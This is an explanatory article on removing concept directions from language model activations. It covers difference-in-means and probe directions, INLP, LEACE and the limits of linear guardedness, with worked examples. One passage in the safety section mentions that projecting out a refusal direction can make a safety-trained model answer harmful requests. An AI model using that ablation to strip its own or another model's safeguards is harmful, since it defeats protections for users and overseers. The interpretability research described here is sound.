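# What remains after a concept direction is projected out of model activations

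## What does it mean to project a concept direction out of activations?

Projecting out a concept direction is a way of editing a neural network's internal computation. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Many features of the text, such as a person's gender or the harmfulness of a request, appear in the activations partly as differences along one direction. Projection removes whatever lies along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The concept can remain in the activations even after the direction has been removed completely.

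### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which send each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that the model computes at one layer for one token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models, which anyone can download. Both have 2,880 numbers per activation, and the larger has 36 layers while the smaller has 24. If we record one activation per layer for each token, a text of a thousand tokens produces 36,000 activations in the larger model, or just over 100 million numbers. The 18 open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) have up to 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation.

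*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how transformer layers pass information to one another. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a stored vector for that word or word piece. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, does its own computation and adds the result back in. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Layers also contain attention heads, which read from one token's residual stream and write into another's. Information about the subject of a sentence can therefore be present at several tokens at once, so deleting it at one token may leave it at others.

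### Concept directions and probes

The case for deleting a direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the claim that models encode human-interpretable concepts as linear directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a stricter version, in which an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If this version were completely accurate, erasing a concept would mean subtracting its vector.

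There are reasons to be cautious about the hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that it is a family of claims, including that a concept shifts activations by a constant amount and that a linear formula can read the concept off. Some concepts also need more than one direction. For example, models can represent days of the week and months as circles, which take two dimensions. Karlekar and colleagues point out that a direction learned in one context often fails in another. A concept direction is therefore best understood only as a direction along which activations differ depending on whether the concept is present, and a concept may have more than one such direction.

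Researchers commonly find a concept direction in one of two ways. One is the difference in means. They record activations at the same layer for examples with and without the concept, average each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. The other is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, sums the results with a constant b, and classifies the example by whether w·x + b is above or below zero. Its weights w, scaled to length one, also give a direction. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also use squares and products of the numbers, so it doesn't give a single direction.

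The mean difference and the probe weights can point in quite different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth* with a drawing of hypothetical data, and a numerical example shows the same thing. Let truth move a two-number activation by t along (1, 0), where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Let an unrelated feature move it by s along (1, 1), where s varies widely and independently of t. The activation is then (t + s, s). Averaging cancels s, so the difference in means points along (1, 0), the direction in which truth moves the activation. A probe does best with weights proportional to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away, because (t + s) − s = t recovers the label perfectly.

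The probe's direction is better here for detecting truth but worse for deleting it. Removing the difference in means leaves (0, s), which contains no information about truth. Removing the probe's direction leaves (s + t/2, s + t/2). The old probe then returns the same value for every statement, but true and false statements still have different averages, which a newly trained probe can use to tell them apart. According to a post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the erasure method LEACE, neutralising the difference-in-means direction is both necessary and sufficient to remove the linearly available information about any concept with two values.

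Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the two vectors being different kinds of object: a mean difference is a displacement, while probe weights are used to measure displacements. If the first number of every activation is multiplied by ten, the first entry of the mean difference also grows tenfold, but the matching probe weight has to shrink tenfold to give the same output.

Mean differences also seem more stable than probe weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated directions on separate halves of the same data and measured how well they agreed. For English text in one small model, agreement was 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for probe weights. For Yoruba it was 0.105 and −0.016, so neither method had found a direction that it would make sense to remove. The ranking might change at a layer chosen to suit the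 probe, which the experiment did not test.

### The projection formula

Take an activation x and a unit vector v, meaning a direction of length one. The dot product x·v, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up, measures how far x extends along v. Subtracting that much of v gives the projection:

x' = x − (x·v)v

If x = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v = (1.56, 2.08) from x leaves x' = (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of x' and v is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so x' is orthogonal (at right angles) to v. The vector's length drops from about 3.16 to 1.8.

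The projection maps x, and every activation that differs from x only by a multiple of v, to the same point x'. We can therefore infer how far x extended along v only from other parts of x that varied with it. A language model leaves a lot of room for this, since an activation of 2,880 numbers keeps 2,879 dimensions after the projection.

This is the orthogonal projection. An oblique projection also removes a direction, but it may use a different direction to measure how much to subtract. *LEACE* (2023) finds the smallest edit that prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept, and that edit is in general an oblique projection.

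Subtracting the whole component sets it to zero, and zero is not a neutral value. Suppose x·v averages 3 on text with the concept and 1 on text without it, for an overall average of 2 when the groups are equally large. Zero then lies outside the usual range of both groups, and the edit shifts every activation, including those in which the concept never appeared. The alternative is to set the component to its average m:

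x' = x − (x·v − m)v

With m = 2, the example becomes (2.64, 0.52), whose component along v is 2. Zeroing the component and setting it to m are interchangeable for a linear probe, because the results differ by the constant vector mv, which the probe's constant term can absorb. But the later layers of a network are nonlinear and were trained on components of around 2. If behaviour changes after zeroing, the cause may be the unfamiliar value rather than the missing concept. The LEACE formula includes a constant term that keeps the average unchanged.

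### From word vectors to language models

Language researchers first used the formula to correct bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, tables that assign one fixed vector to each word. Their embeddings were trained on Google News text and had 300 numbers per word. Simple arithmetic on the vectors produced the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", and also the one in the paper's title.

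"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" finds a gender direction by subtracting the word vectors within ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". The differences were not parallel, so the paper uses the main direction they share, g. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", it replaces the vector w with w − (w·g)g and rescales the result to length one. It does not neutralise words like "brother", whose definition includes gender. Schmidt had independently proposed a blunter method, which deletes several gender dimensions from the whole embedding.

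Bolukbasi and colleagues only had to edit a stored table once. A language model computes new activations for every text, so the edit has to happen while the model runs. Extra code interrupts the computation at a chosen layer, applies the formula and passes the result on. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged, including those that compute the concept. Switching off the code restores the original model.

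Researchers can also remove the direction by editing the weights. Each layer writes into the residual stream through a linear map W, and replacing W with W − v(vᵀW) prevents that map from writing anything along v, whatever the input. Making the same change to the embeddings and everything else that writes into the residual stream, including constant terms, keeps v out of it entirely. A run-time edit can be limited to one layer or certain tokens, which suits experiments, but anyone who downloads the weights gets only the changes made to the weights themselves.

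One reason to project out a concept is fairness, such as preventing a classifier from using gender or race. *LEACE* also describes projection as a way to study causation in models, in which researchers remove a concept and observe how behaviour changes. A probe alone cannot show whether a model uses a concept, since information can be present in activations without affecting behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a direction in a small Qwen model that carried statistically significant information about the behaviour under study, but removing it did not change that behaviour.

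The third reason is safety. Researchers hope to delete things like deception or knowledge of how to make weapons. But people can also use projection to make a model less safe. Yao and colleagues discuss earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a refusal direction by difference in means and projected it out. Karlekar and colleagues note that intervening on such a direction can make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests.

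### What can remain, and what else can go

If a researcher projects out a gender direction and the old gender probe drops to chance, that is weak evidence of erasure, because the edit deleted what the probe measured. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rank detectors by how much they may differ from the original. The mildest test reuses the old direction. Progressively stricter tests fit a new linear probe, fit a new nonlinear probe, look at another layer, and use a separate model. Most of these tests correspond to a sense in which a concept can remain.

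*A linear classifier can still predict the concept.* In the truth example above, deleting the probe's direction makes that probe useless, but a new probe can still use the mean difference. When no linear classifier beats a constant guess, the activations satisfy linear guardedness, the condition that LEACE achieves. This condition applies only to the data as a whole. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fitted separate linear probes within each class of the model's task. On Bias in Bios, a set of biographies with occupation as the task and gender as the concept, most erasure methods passed the overall test but still left a lot of information about gender within occupations.

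A nonlinear classifier can still detect the concept after the edit. For example, a coordinate might take the values +2 and −2 equally often when the concept is present, and +1 and −1 equally often when it is absent. Both averages are zero, and a linear probe gets nothing from the coordinate. But its square is always 4 when the concept is present and 1 when it is absent. Language models contain many nonlinear operations, so they may also be able to use the information that remains.

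*The network can rebuild the concept.* A correlated direction may have survived at the same layer, or an attention head may copy the concept from an unedited token. Later layers may also recompute it from the rest of the activation, or compensate for the removal in other ways, which is called self-repair.

In one experiment by Fel and colleagues, the three senses gave different results. They trained DINOv2, an image model, to tell land birds from water birds while LEACE erased the photo's background from the activations at layer 9. They scored detectors of the background by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. At layer 9, the original direction scored 0.44, a newly fitted linear probe 0.59, and a nonlinear probe above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. All of the model's weights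 could adapt to the erasure during training, so there was ample opportunity for the background information to move into a nonlinear form. The experiment therefore shows that the information can survive in this way, but not what happens when someone edits a finished model.

Collateral damage is the loss of information other than the concept. It has to be measured separately from whether probes can still detect the concept, because replacing every activation at a layer with the same vector would make every probe there fail, linear or not, but would also ruin the model. Projection causes collateral damage whenever another concept's direction is not orthogonal to v. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), projection turns another concept's vector (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), which is a fifth shorter.

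In an example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, a step separate from neutralising makes pairs such as grandmother and grandfather equally close to every neutral word. This erases a difference in usage, since English speakers can grandfather a regulation but cannot grandmother one. *MANCE* (2026) tests for such damage by training a probe for a control concept, which the edit should leave alone, and comparing the probe's accuracy before and after the edit. It then ranks erasure methods by how little of the target concept a fresh nonlinear probe recovers when each method stays within the same limit on damage to the control.

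## When does projection defeat every linear classifier?

*LEACE* proves that projection defeats every linear classifier if and only if the edited activations have the same average whether or not the concept is present. Comparing the two averages is therefore enough to check all linear classifiers. The proof also explains why deleting the direction of a trained probe usually leaves information behind, and it leads to a formula for the projection that changes the activations least.

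### Equal averages

The theorem shows that three statements about activations x and concept labels z are equivalent:

- No linear classifier predicts z from x better than a constant guess, which is linear guardedness.
- The average activation is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label.

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. The cross-covariance lists the covariance of each number in the activation with the label z. If a share p of the examples has the concept, and z is 1 for those examples and 0 for the rest, then the cross-covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' mean activations, so it is zero exactly when those means are equal.

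The proof that equal averages are enough uses Jensen's inequality. For any convex (bowl-shaped) function, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average input. The usual training losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex in the classifier's output, which for any linear classifier is w·x + b.

1. Within each class, the average loss is at least the loss at that class's average output.
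2. Because the classifier is linear, the average output is simply its output at the class's average activation.
3. If every class has the same average activation m, then the average output is w·m + b for all of them. The classifier's loss is therefore at least the loss of always answering w·m + b, which is a constant guess.

The converse holds because some linear classifier beats the best constant guess whenever the class averages differ. The best constant guess has all its weights at zero. From there, cross-entropy loss falls fastest when the weights move along the cross-covariance, so a small step in that direction lowers the loss unless the cross-covariance is zero, which happens only when the averages are equal.

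A linear edit P changes the cross-covariance c to Pc, and adding a constant to the activations doesn't affect covariance, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pc = 0. P therefore has to delete one direction, the difference in means, for a concept with two values, and at most k − 1 directions for a concept with k values. This condition restricts only what P deletes, so we can choose where P sends everything else.

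"Better than a constant guess" refers here to loss, and a classifier can have good accuracy without a good loss. Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for 90% of examples with the concept and −9 for the other 10%. For examples without the concept, it is −1 for 90% and +9 for the other 10%. Both averages are zero, so a logistic regression trained on this number gives it zero weight. But the rule "above zero means the concept is present" is right 90% of the time.

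*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) identifies such outliers as the weakness of equalising means. It proposes using Tukey medians instead, which are central points that a few outliers cannot move far. This guarantees a minimum number of classification errors, but Tukey medians take too long to compute in hundreds of dimensions, so the paper recommends means in practice. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that equal means do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score either. In the example above, the AUROC would be 0.81.

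### Why deleting a probe's direction is not enough

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and there are two equally large groups of activations. The activations average (1, 1) with the concept and (−1, −1) without it, so the difference in means is (2, 2). Within each group, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The second number is noisier, so the best probe gives it less weight. Dividing each entry of the mean difference by its variance gives weights of (2, 0.5), and this probe is right 87% of the time.

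If we delete the probe's direction, only the perpendicular direction, (−0.5, 2), is left. The two groups' averages are still 1.46 apart there, with a standard deviation of 1.96 in each group, and a new probe is right 64.5% of the time. If we delete (2, 2) instead, the averages coincide and accuracy falls to 50%.

A theorem from EleutherAI explains this. Any linear probe that beats a constant guess must have weights whose dot product with the difference in means is positive. In the example, the dot product is 5 for the original probe and 3 for the new one. The two probes are at right angles, but both depend on the same difference in means, and deleting one probe's direction removes only part of it.

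Researchers first dealt with the leftover information by repeating the deletion. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, deletes its direction, and repeats on what is left until no such classifier beats guessing the most common label. In the two-number example, this takes two rounds, and the second deletes the only remaining dimension.

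Real data can take many more rounds. In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues used word vectors for thousands of male-biased and female-biased words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. For vectors from BERT, an early transformer language model, they used 300 classifiers. They concluded that gender takes up dozens to hundreds of directions. They had some evidence for this, since a linear classifier still reached 80.7% after they deleted the ten directions given by Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

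The number of rounds of deletion is a poor measure of how many directions a concept takes up. One round is enough only if the probe's weights are parallel to the difference in means. This happens when the activation's coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but otherwise it is a coincidence. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that mixing the coordinates can raise the count from one to two, even though a single well-chosen deletion would work in both cases. They also simulated a two-dimensional concept in an eight-dimensional space, deleting one probe direction at a time until the cross-covariance was zero. This took two rounds in the best-behaved coordinates. After they stretched and mixed the coordinates, it took eight, which deleted the entire space. In practice, researchers stop once the probe's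 accuracy is low enough, which may take fewer rounds.

The type of classifier also matters. INLP often uses support vector machines, which place their boundary using mainly the examples closest to it. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that the resulting direction may not reflect how most of the examples are distributed. Their alternative, mean projection, deletes the difference in means once. In the gender experiment with word vectors, which had three equal groups (male, female and neutral), mean projection deleted two directions and reduced classifiers to about 34% accuracy, close to the 33% expected from guessing. INLP took 10 to 15 rounds to reach about the same accuracy.

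INLP changed the word vectors in other ways that mean projection did not. For example, the vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better after INLP. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections after mean projection, so the improvement probably had little to do with gender. This is a problem for anyone who uses INLP to find out what a concept does in a model, because the later rounds may change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept.

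Ravfogel and others later developed RLACE, which looks for the orthogonal projection under which the best linear classifier does worst. It trains a classifier and a projection against each other, so it can succeed while removing far fewer directions than INLP. But it finds its projection by gradual optimisation, while LEACE can compute one directly.

### LEACE in three steps

Mean projection already achieves linear guardedness for a concept with two values, so the remaining question is whether a smaller edit could do the same. *LEACE* finds the edit with the smallest mean squared change to the activations, among all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant. It has three steps:

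1. Whiten the activations. Subtract the average activation m, then apply a linear map W that makes all the numbers uncorrelated with variance one.
2. Project. In whitened coordinates, the difference in means and the weights of the least-squares probe point the same way, so an orthogonal projection can delete both at once.
3. Unwhiten. Undo W and add m back.

Written as one formula, this is

x' = x − W⁻¹QW(x − m)

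where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened cross-covariance, meaning that it keeps only the part to be subtracted. If some directions have no variance at all, a pseudoinverse takes the place of W⁻¹.

This is the smallest edit because whitening separates the part we have to delete from the rest. Each number in the original activation is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates. For a concept with two values, we can rotate those coordinates so that only one of them covaries with the concept. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, so the mean squared change to the activation is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The weights on the concept's coordinate have to become zero, and changing any other weight would only add to the total, so the best edit leaves the others unchanged. This argument applies to each number in the activation separately, so the same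 edit is still the best if we care about some numbers more than others.

For a concept with two values, the whole procedure comes down to one subtraction:

x' = x − [w·(x − m) / w·d] d

Here d is the difference in means and w is the weight vector of the least-squares probe. LEACE uses both directions from the previous section, measuring the concept with w and subtracting along d. An orthogonal projection has to use d for both steps, so it also subtracts unrelated variation that happens to lie along d. The best edit is usually oblique because w discounts that variation.

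*LEACE* uses four points to show that its method can erase a concept while changing the activations less than orthogonal projection does. The activations (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the concept, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) do not. The group averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference in means lies along the second axis. Orthogonal projection sets the second number to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. But the second number equals the first plus 1 when the concept is present and the first minus 1 when it is absent. LEACE removes only this plus or minus 1, which makes the two numbers equal. The points (1, 2) and (1, 0) both end up at (1, 1), and the other two at (−1, −1). Every point moves by 1, so the mean squared change is 1, half that of orthogonal projection. The concept cannot be recovered after either method.

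This has the same structure as the earlier truth example, in which the activation was (t + s, s). Projecting out the difference in means left (0, s), while LEACE would leave (s, s), the full contribution of the unrelated feature s.

Applying each edit to the example with mean difference (2, 2) gives the following results. The last column measures changes after centring the activations.

| Edit | Accuracy of the best new linear probe | Mean squared change |
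|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 0 |
| Delete the probe's direction | 64.5% | 2.6 |
| Delete the difference in means (orthogonal) | 50% | 4.5 |
| LEACE (oblique) | 50% | 3.6 |

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept direction by orthogonal projection is the same as LEACE's oblique projection if the activations have mean zero and are white. Language model activations generally don't meet these conditions, so the choice of projection matters. A variant of LEACE makes a smaller edit by using each example's true label, which is rarely available while a model is running.

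Oblique projections can make vectors longer. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) works out the geometry for two features whose directions have cosine ρ. Removing one feature orthogonally shrinks the other's direction to √(1 − ρ²) of its length. An oblique projection can preserve the second feature exactly, but it must then stretch some other vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That factor is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 for a cosine of 0.99. In the LEACE experiments, applying oblique projections at every layer of some language models made activations at particular layers grow until the computation broke down. Mixing in some of the orthogonal projection fixed this. The mixture still achieves linear guardedness, because both projections send the cross-covariance to zero.

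The smallest edit is not necessarily the most useful one. LEACE does not take into account what the activations are used for, so it may disturb directions that matter for the task. Projections that remove the same concept can differ in where they send the activations, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) chooses one that keeps the covariance between activations and task labels unchanged. However, He et al. note that for a concept with two values, this method deletes the same direction as LEACE, and that a linear classifier fully retrained without regularisation would make the same predictions after either edit. The choice between such projections therefore matters most when the activations feed into something that isn't retrained, such as the later layers of a finished language model.

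### Removing gender from biographies

The main test of LEACE on a practical task uses Bias in Bios, the biographies labelled by gender and profession. BERT turns each biography into a vector, and a logistic regression predicts the profession from it. After LEACE removed gender from the vectors, new linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance. *LEACE* reports that no other method in the comparison achieved this with a small edit, and that RLACE, which came close, was about a hundred times slower.

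Removing gender lowered the profession classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. To measure bias, the researchers compared how often the classifier correctly classified women and men in each profession, then took the root mean square of the differences. This gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing nearly two thirds of the improvement, while accuracy rose only to 78.1%.

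This does not contradict the theorem, because linear guardedness applies only to the dataset as a whole, while the gender gap compares men and women who have the same profession. To protect gender within professions too, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier in their own biography experiment on a single profession. The gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

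He and colleagues prove that we can't have both kinds of protection if the concept and the task are related, unless we give up the linear information about the task. Suppose that 30% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% of the men are. A score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, whatever their gender, would average 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men. Linear guardedness rules out that difference, so any linear score that still separates nurses from other people must have different averages for men and women among the nurses, among the others, or in both groups.

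They also looked for this leftover signal in images, applying LEACE to the outputs of four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the concept to erase. The concept remained detectable within task groups for all four models. In hospital X-rays, they could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They also developed a version of LEACE that removes the differences within task groups, which takes at most two directions when the task and concept each have two values. With this version, the concept can still be predictable from the task, so linear guardedness no longer holds for the dataset as a whole.

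### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee applies to the labels and activations used to fit the projection. Labels can be systematically wrong. EleutherAI gives the example of truth labels that reflect human misconceptions, and also describes the case of a model that relies on a related concept instead of the labelled one. Equalising the averages for the labelled concept does not equalise them for the related one.

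Activations can also change after the projection is fitted. A projection fitted on biographies may leave a difference in means on news articles, and Ravfogel and colleagues caution that INLP depends on training data from the same distribution as the data it is later applied to. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that a network that keeps training can move private information into directions that a fixed projection does not delete. Editing one layer also changes the activations in the next, so concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer, fits the projections one layer at a time.

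Sampling error also limits projection, because researchers estimate the difference in means from n examples and the estimate is slightly off in each of the d dimensions. He and colleagues show that if the concept is easy to detect before the edit, the squared difference in means that remains on new data, measured in whitened coordinates, scales with d/n. The remainder therefore grows with the number of dimensions but not with the strength of the concept.

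For two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions, the squared remainder is about 4d/n, where d is the number of values in each activation vector and n is the number of examples used to fit the projection. With d = 2,880 and n = 10,000, this is 1.15, and an ideal linear probe trained on unlimited new data could still be right about 70% of the time. If we fitted the projection on a million examples, the probe would be right about 52% of the time. Projections fitted on a few thousand labelled prompts may therefore leave a good deal of linear information, even though the theorem is correct.

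Testing on the data used for fitting would hide this problem. The projection makes the averages equal on that data, so a logistic regression learns zero weights and gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Jin and colleagues treat such a score only as a check on the algebra. For a real test, they split the data three ways, fitting the projection on one part, training a new probe on another and measuring that probe's accuracy on the third.

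The guarantee can also fail when one linear classifier feeds into another. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) study guardedness against log-linear models, which compute linear scores and convert them into probabilities with a softmax. For example, suppose activations form four clusters, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the concept is present only in the first two. The activations with the concept and those without it both average (0, 0), so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. A softmax classifier with four classes can still identify the cluster, since it computes one linear score per cluster and picks the highest. A second classifier can then predict the concept from the first one's output.

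"Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications" proves that, under certain assumptions, a first classifier's answers cannot leak the removed concept to a second classifier if the concept and the answers both have only two values. Its experiments used BERT representations of biographies from which RLACE had removed gender. With two professions, linear classifiers were at most 2 percentage points better than guessing the majority. With four to eight classes, a softmax classifier could pass on gender perfectly to a second classifier. It was trained specifically to do this, so an ordinary profession classifier might leak much less.

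This matters for language models because they end with a softmax over tens of thousands of tokens or more. If the last layer's activations satisfy linear guardedness, each token's score has the same average with and without the concept, but which token scores highest can still depend on the concept.

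## What does the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem say about what is left?

To remove one variable's influence from another, statisticians predict the second from the first by linear regression and keep the residual, the part that the prediction misses. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem describes the coefficients that a later regression on that residual will find. One version of LEACE produces exactly this residual, so the theorem also applies to concept erasure. However, the theorem covers only regression coefficients, and the residual can still contain the concept.

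### The theorem and its proof

In the early twentieth century, economists disagreed about how to study variables that drift over time, such as the price of a good and the quantity sold. Some subtracted a linear trend from each variable before running a regression, while others added time to the regression as an extra variable. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved in 1933 that the two methods give the same coefficients, and Michael Lovell extended the result in 1963 to any set of variables. According to *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020), statisticians had known the result since Yule's work of 1907, and it follows from linear algebra alone, with no assumptions about how the data arose.

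Let y be an outcome, x the variable of interest and z the variable whose influence we want to remove. The theorem says that x gets the same coefficient from both of these procedures:

- Regress y on x and z together.
- Regress x on z, keep the residual r, and regress y on r alone.

In the proof, each variable is a vector with one entry per example, and we assume each variable has mean zero. Two variables are then uncorrelated exactly when their dot product is zero.

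1. The full regression gives y = bx + cz + e. The error e is uncorrelated with x and with z, since otherwise a different b or c would fit better.
2. Regressing x on z gives x = az + r. For the same reason, r is uncorrelated with z.
3. Since r = x − az is a combination of x and z, it is also uncorrelated with e.
4. Taking the dot product of r with the first equation gives r·y = b(r·x) + c(r·z) + r·e. The last two terms are zero, and r·x equals r·r, so b = (r·y)/(r·r). This is the slope from regressing y on r.

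*A simple proof of the FWL Theorem* carries out the same argument with matrices, which covers any number of variables.

Suppose four examples have z = (−1, −1, 1, 1), x = (−2, 0, 0, 2) and y = (−4, 2, −2, 4). Regressing y on x alone gives a slope of x·y / x·x = 16/8 = 2. Regressing x on z gives a slope of 1, which leaves the residual r = x − z = (−1, 1, −1, 1). Regressing y on r gives a slope of r·y / r·r = 12/4 = 3. This matches the coefficient on x in the full regression, because y is exactly 3x − 2z. The slope on x alone was too low because x tends to rise with z, and z lowers y.

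*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that residualising x is crucial but residualising y is optional. In the example, the residual of y on z is (−3, 3, −3, 3). Its slope on r is still 3, but its slope on the original x is only 1.5.

### What this means for activations

Suppose we regress each number in the activations on a gender label, keep the residuals, and use least squares to predict profession from the residuals. By the theorem, the weights are the same as those the original activations would get if we also gave the predictor the gender label as an input. They therefore depend only on how activations vary among people of the same gender, which is useful if we want to know how activations relate to profession with gender held constant.

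The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem is too weak to establish erasure. Holding gender constant in one regression doesn't stop another classifier from predicting gender from the residuals. The theorem is also specific to least squares, so a logistic regression fitted on the residuals will generally not have the same feature weights as one that includes gender as a predictor.

The theorem also assumes that we refit the final regression after the edit, but a trained language model keeps its old weights. Suppose a network computes 3x − 2z, reading x from an edited token and z from an unedited one. Before the edit, its output is y, which averages −1 when z = −1 and +1 when z = 1. If we replace x by r without changing the weights, the output becomes (−1, 5, −5, 1). The averages are now +2 and −2, so the edit has reversed the output's dependence on the concept and doubled its size.

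This happens because the weight of −2 was partly offsetting the z contained in x. A regression refitted on r and z would keep the weight of 3, as the theorem requires, but change the weight on z from −2 to 1, so its output would again be exactly y. A frozen network can't make this adjustment, so removing a concept from one place can strengthen its influence from elsewhere. But refitting isn't always an advantage, since it undid much of the fairness gain in the biography experiment.

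### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

A regression residual is uncorrelated with z, but it is independent of z only if its whole distribution, including its spread and shape, is the same for every value of z.

Suppose one number in the activation is equally likely to be 1 or 7 when the concept is present, and equally likely to be 1 or 3 when it is absent. Subtracting the group averages, 4 and 2, leaves a residual of ±3 with the concept and ±1 without it. As with the earlier values of ±2 and ±1, the residual has zero covariance with the concept, but its size always shows whether the concept is present.

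The two are equivalent when the groups differ only by a shift. In the earlier example with mean difference (2, 2), both groups had the same bell-shaped distribution around their averages. Subtracting each group's average makes the two distributions identical, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can separate them. In real activations, the groups may also differ in spread or shape.

Nonlinear steps inside a network can turn such differences back into a difference in means. The ReLU, a common nonlinear step, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to the residuals above, it produces 0 or 3 with the concept and 0 or 1 without it. The averages are now 1.5 and 0.5, a difference that a linear classifier can use.

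Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, measured this problem in embeddings of chest X-rays, which earlier work had shown to contain information about patients' race, sex and age. They trained a logistic regression on the embeddings to predict pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and tested how strongly the model's predicted probabilities depended on those three attributes.

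Replacing the embeddings with their residuals from a regression on the attributes reduced the dependence but didn't remove it. The coefficient for age fell from 2.237 to 0.453 and the one for Black patients went from −0.483 to −0.117, but both were still statistically significant. The linear score inside the classifier was uncorrelated with age and race, but the sigmoid, which converts scores to probabilities, brought some of the correlation back.

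To solve this, they fit the classifier under the constraint that its final probabilities, after the sigmoid, have zero covariance with the protected attributes. Subtracting a linear prediction from the probabilities would be simpler, but it could produce values below 0 or above 1. With the constraint, the two coefficients fell to −0.011 and −0.001, and the classifier became slightly better at detecting pleural effusion. On three standard fairness datasets, the constraint reduced accuracy by between 1.2 and 2.1 percentage points.

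Rügamer and colleagues caution that their method doesn't make the outputs independent of the protected attributes either. The method also deals with a specified output, whereas a language model performs many more nonlinear steps after an edit to its residual stream. Zero covariance at the edited layer therefore doesn't guarantee zero covariance at the next one.

### Erasing with the label and without it

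Regression and concept projection delete parts of different vectors. In a table with one row per example and one column per number in the activation, regression deletes the part of each column that lies along the column of labels. Each row is one activation, and concept projection deletes the part of it that lies along a concept direction. Regression therefore needs the label of every example it edits, while projection needs labels only to find the direction.

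EleutherAI derived oracle LEACE, the label-dependent version of LEACE. It finds the edited activation that is closest to the original on average and has zero covariance with the label z. We can treat each number in the activation separately, so let x be one of them, with average m, and let x' be its edited value. Let p be the share of examples with the concept, for which z is 1.

1. Regress x on the label, which gives x = m + b(z − p) + r.
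2. For any permitted edit x', the change is x − x' = b(z − p) + (m + r − x').
3. Both r and x' are uncorrelated with z, so the two terms on the right are uncorrelated with each other. The mean squared change is therefore the sum of their mean squares.
4. The edit can't affect the term b(z − p). The other term is zero when x' = m + r, so this is the smallest edit.

The best edit is thus the least-squares residual with the average added back. For a concept with two values, the slope b is the difference between the two group averages. The edit to the whole activation is then

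x' = x − (z − p)d

where d is the difference in means. If the groups are equally large, oracle LEACE subtracts half of d from activations with the concept and adds half of d to those without it.

Every activation in a group moves by the same amount, so differences within the group don't change. Ordinary projection removes any difference along d.

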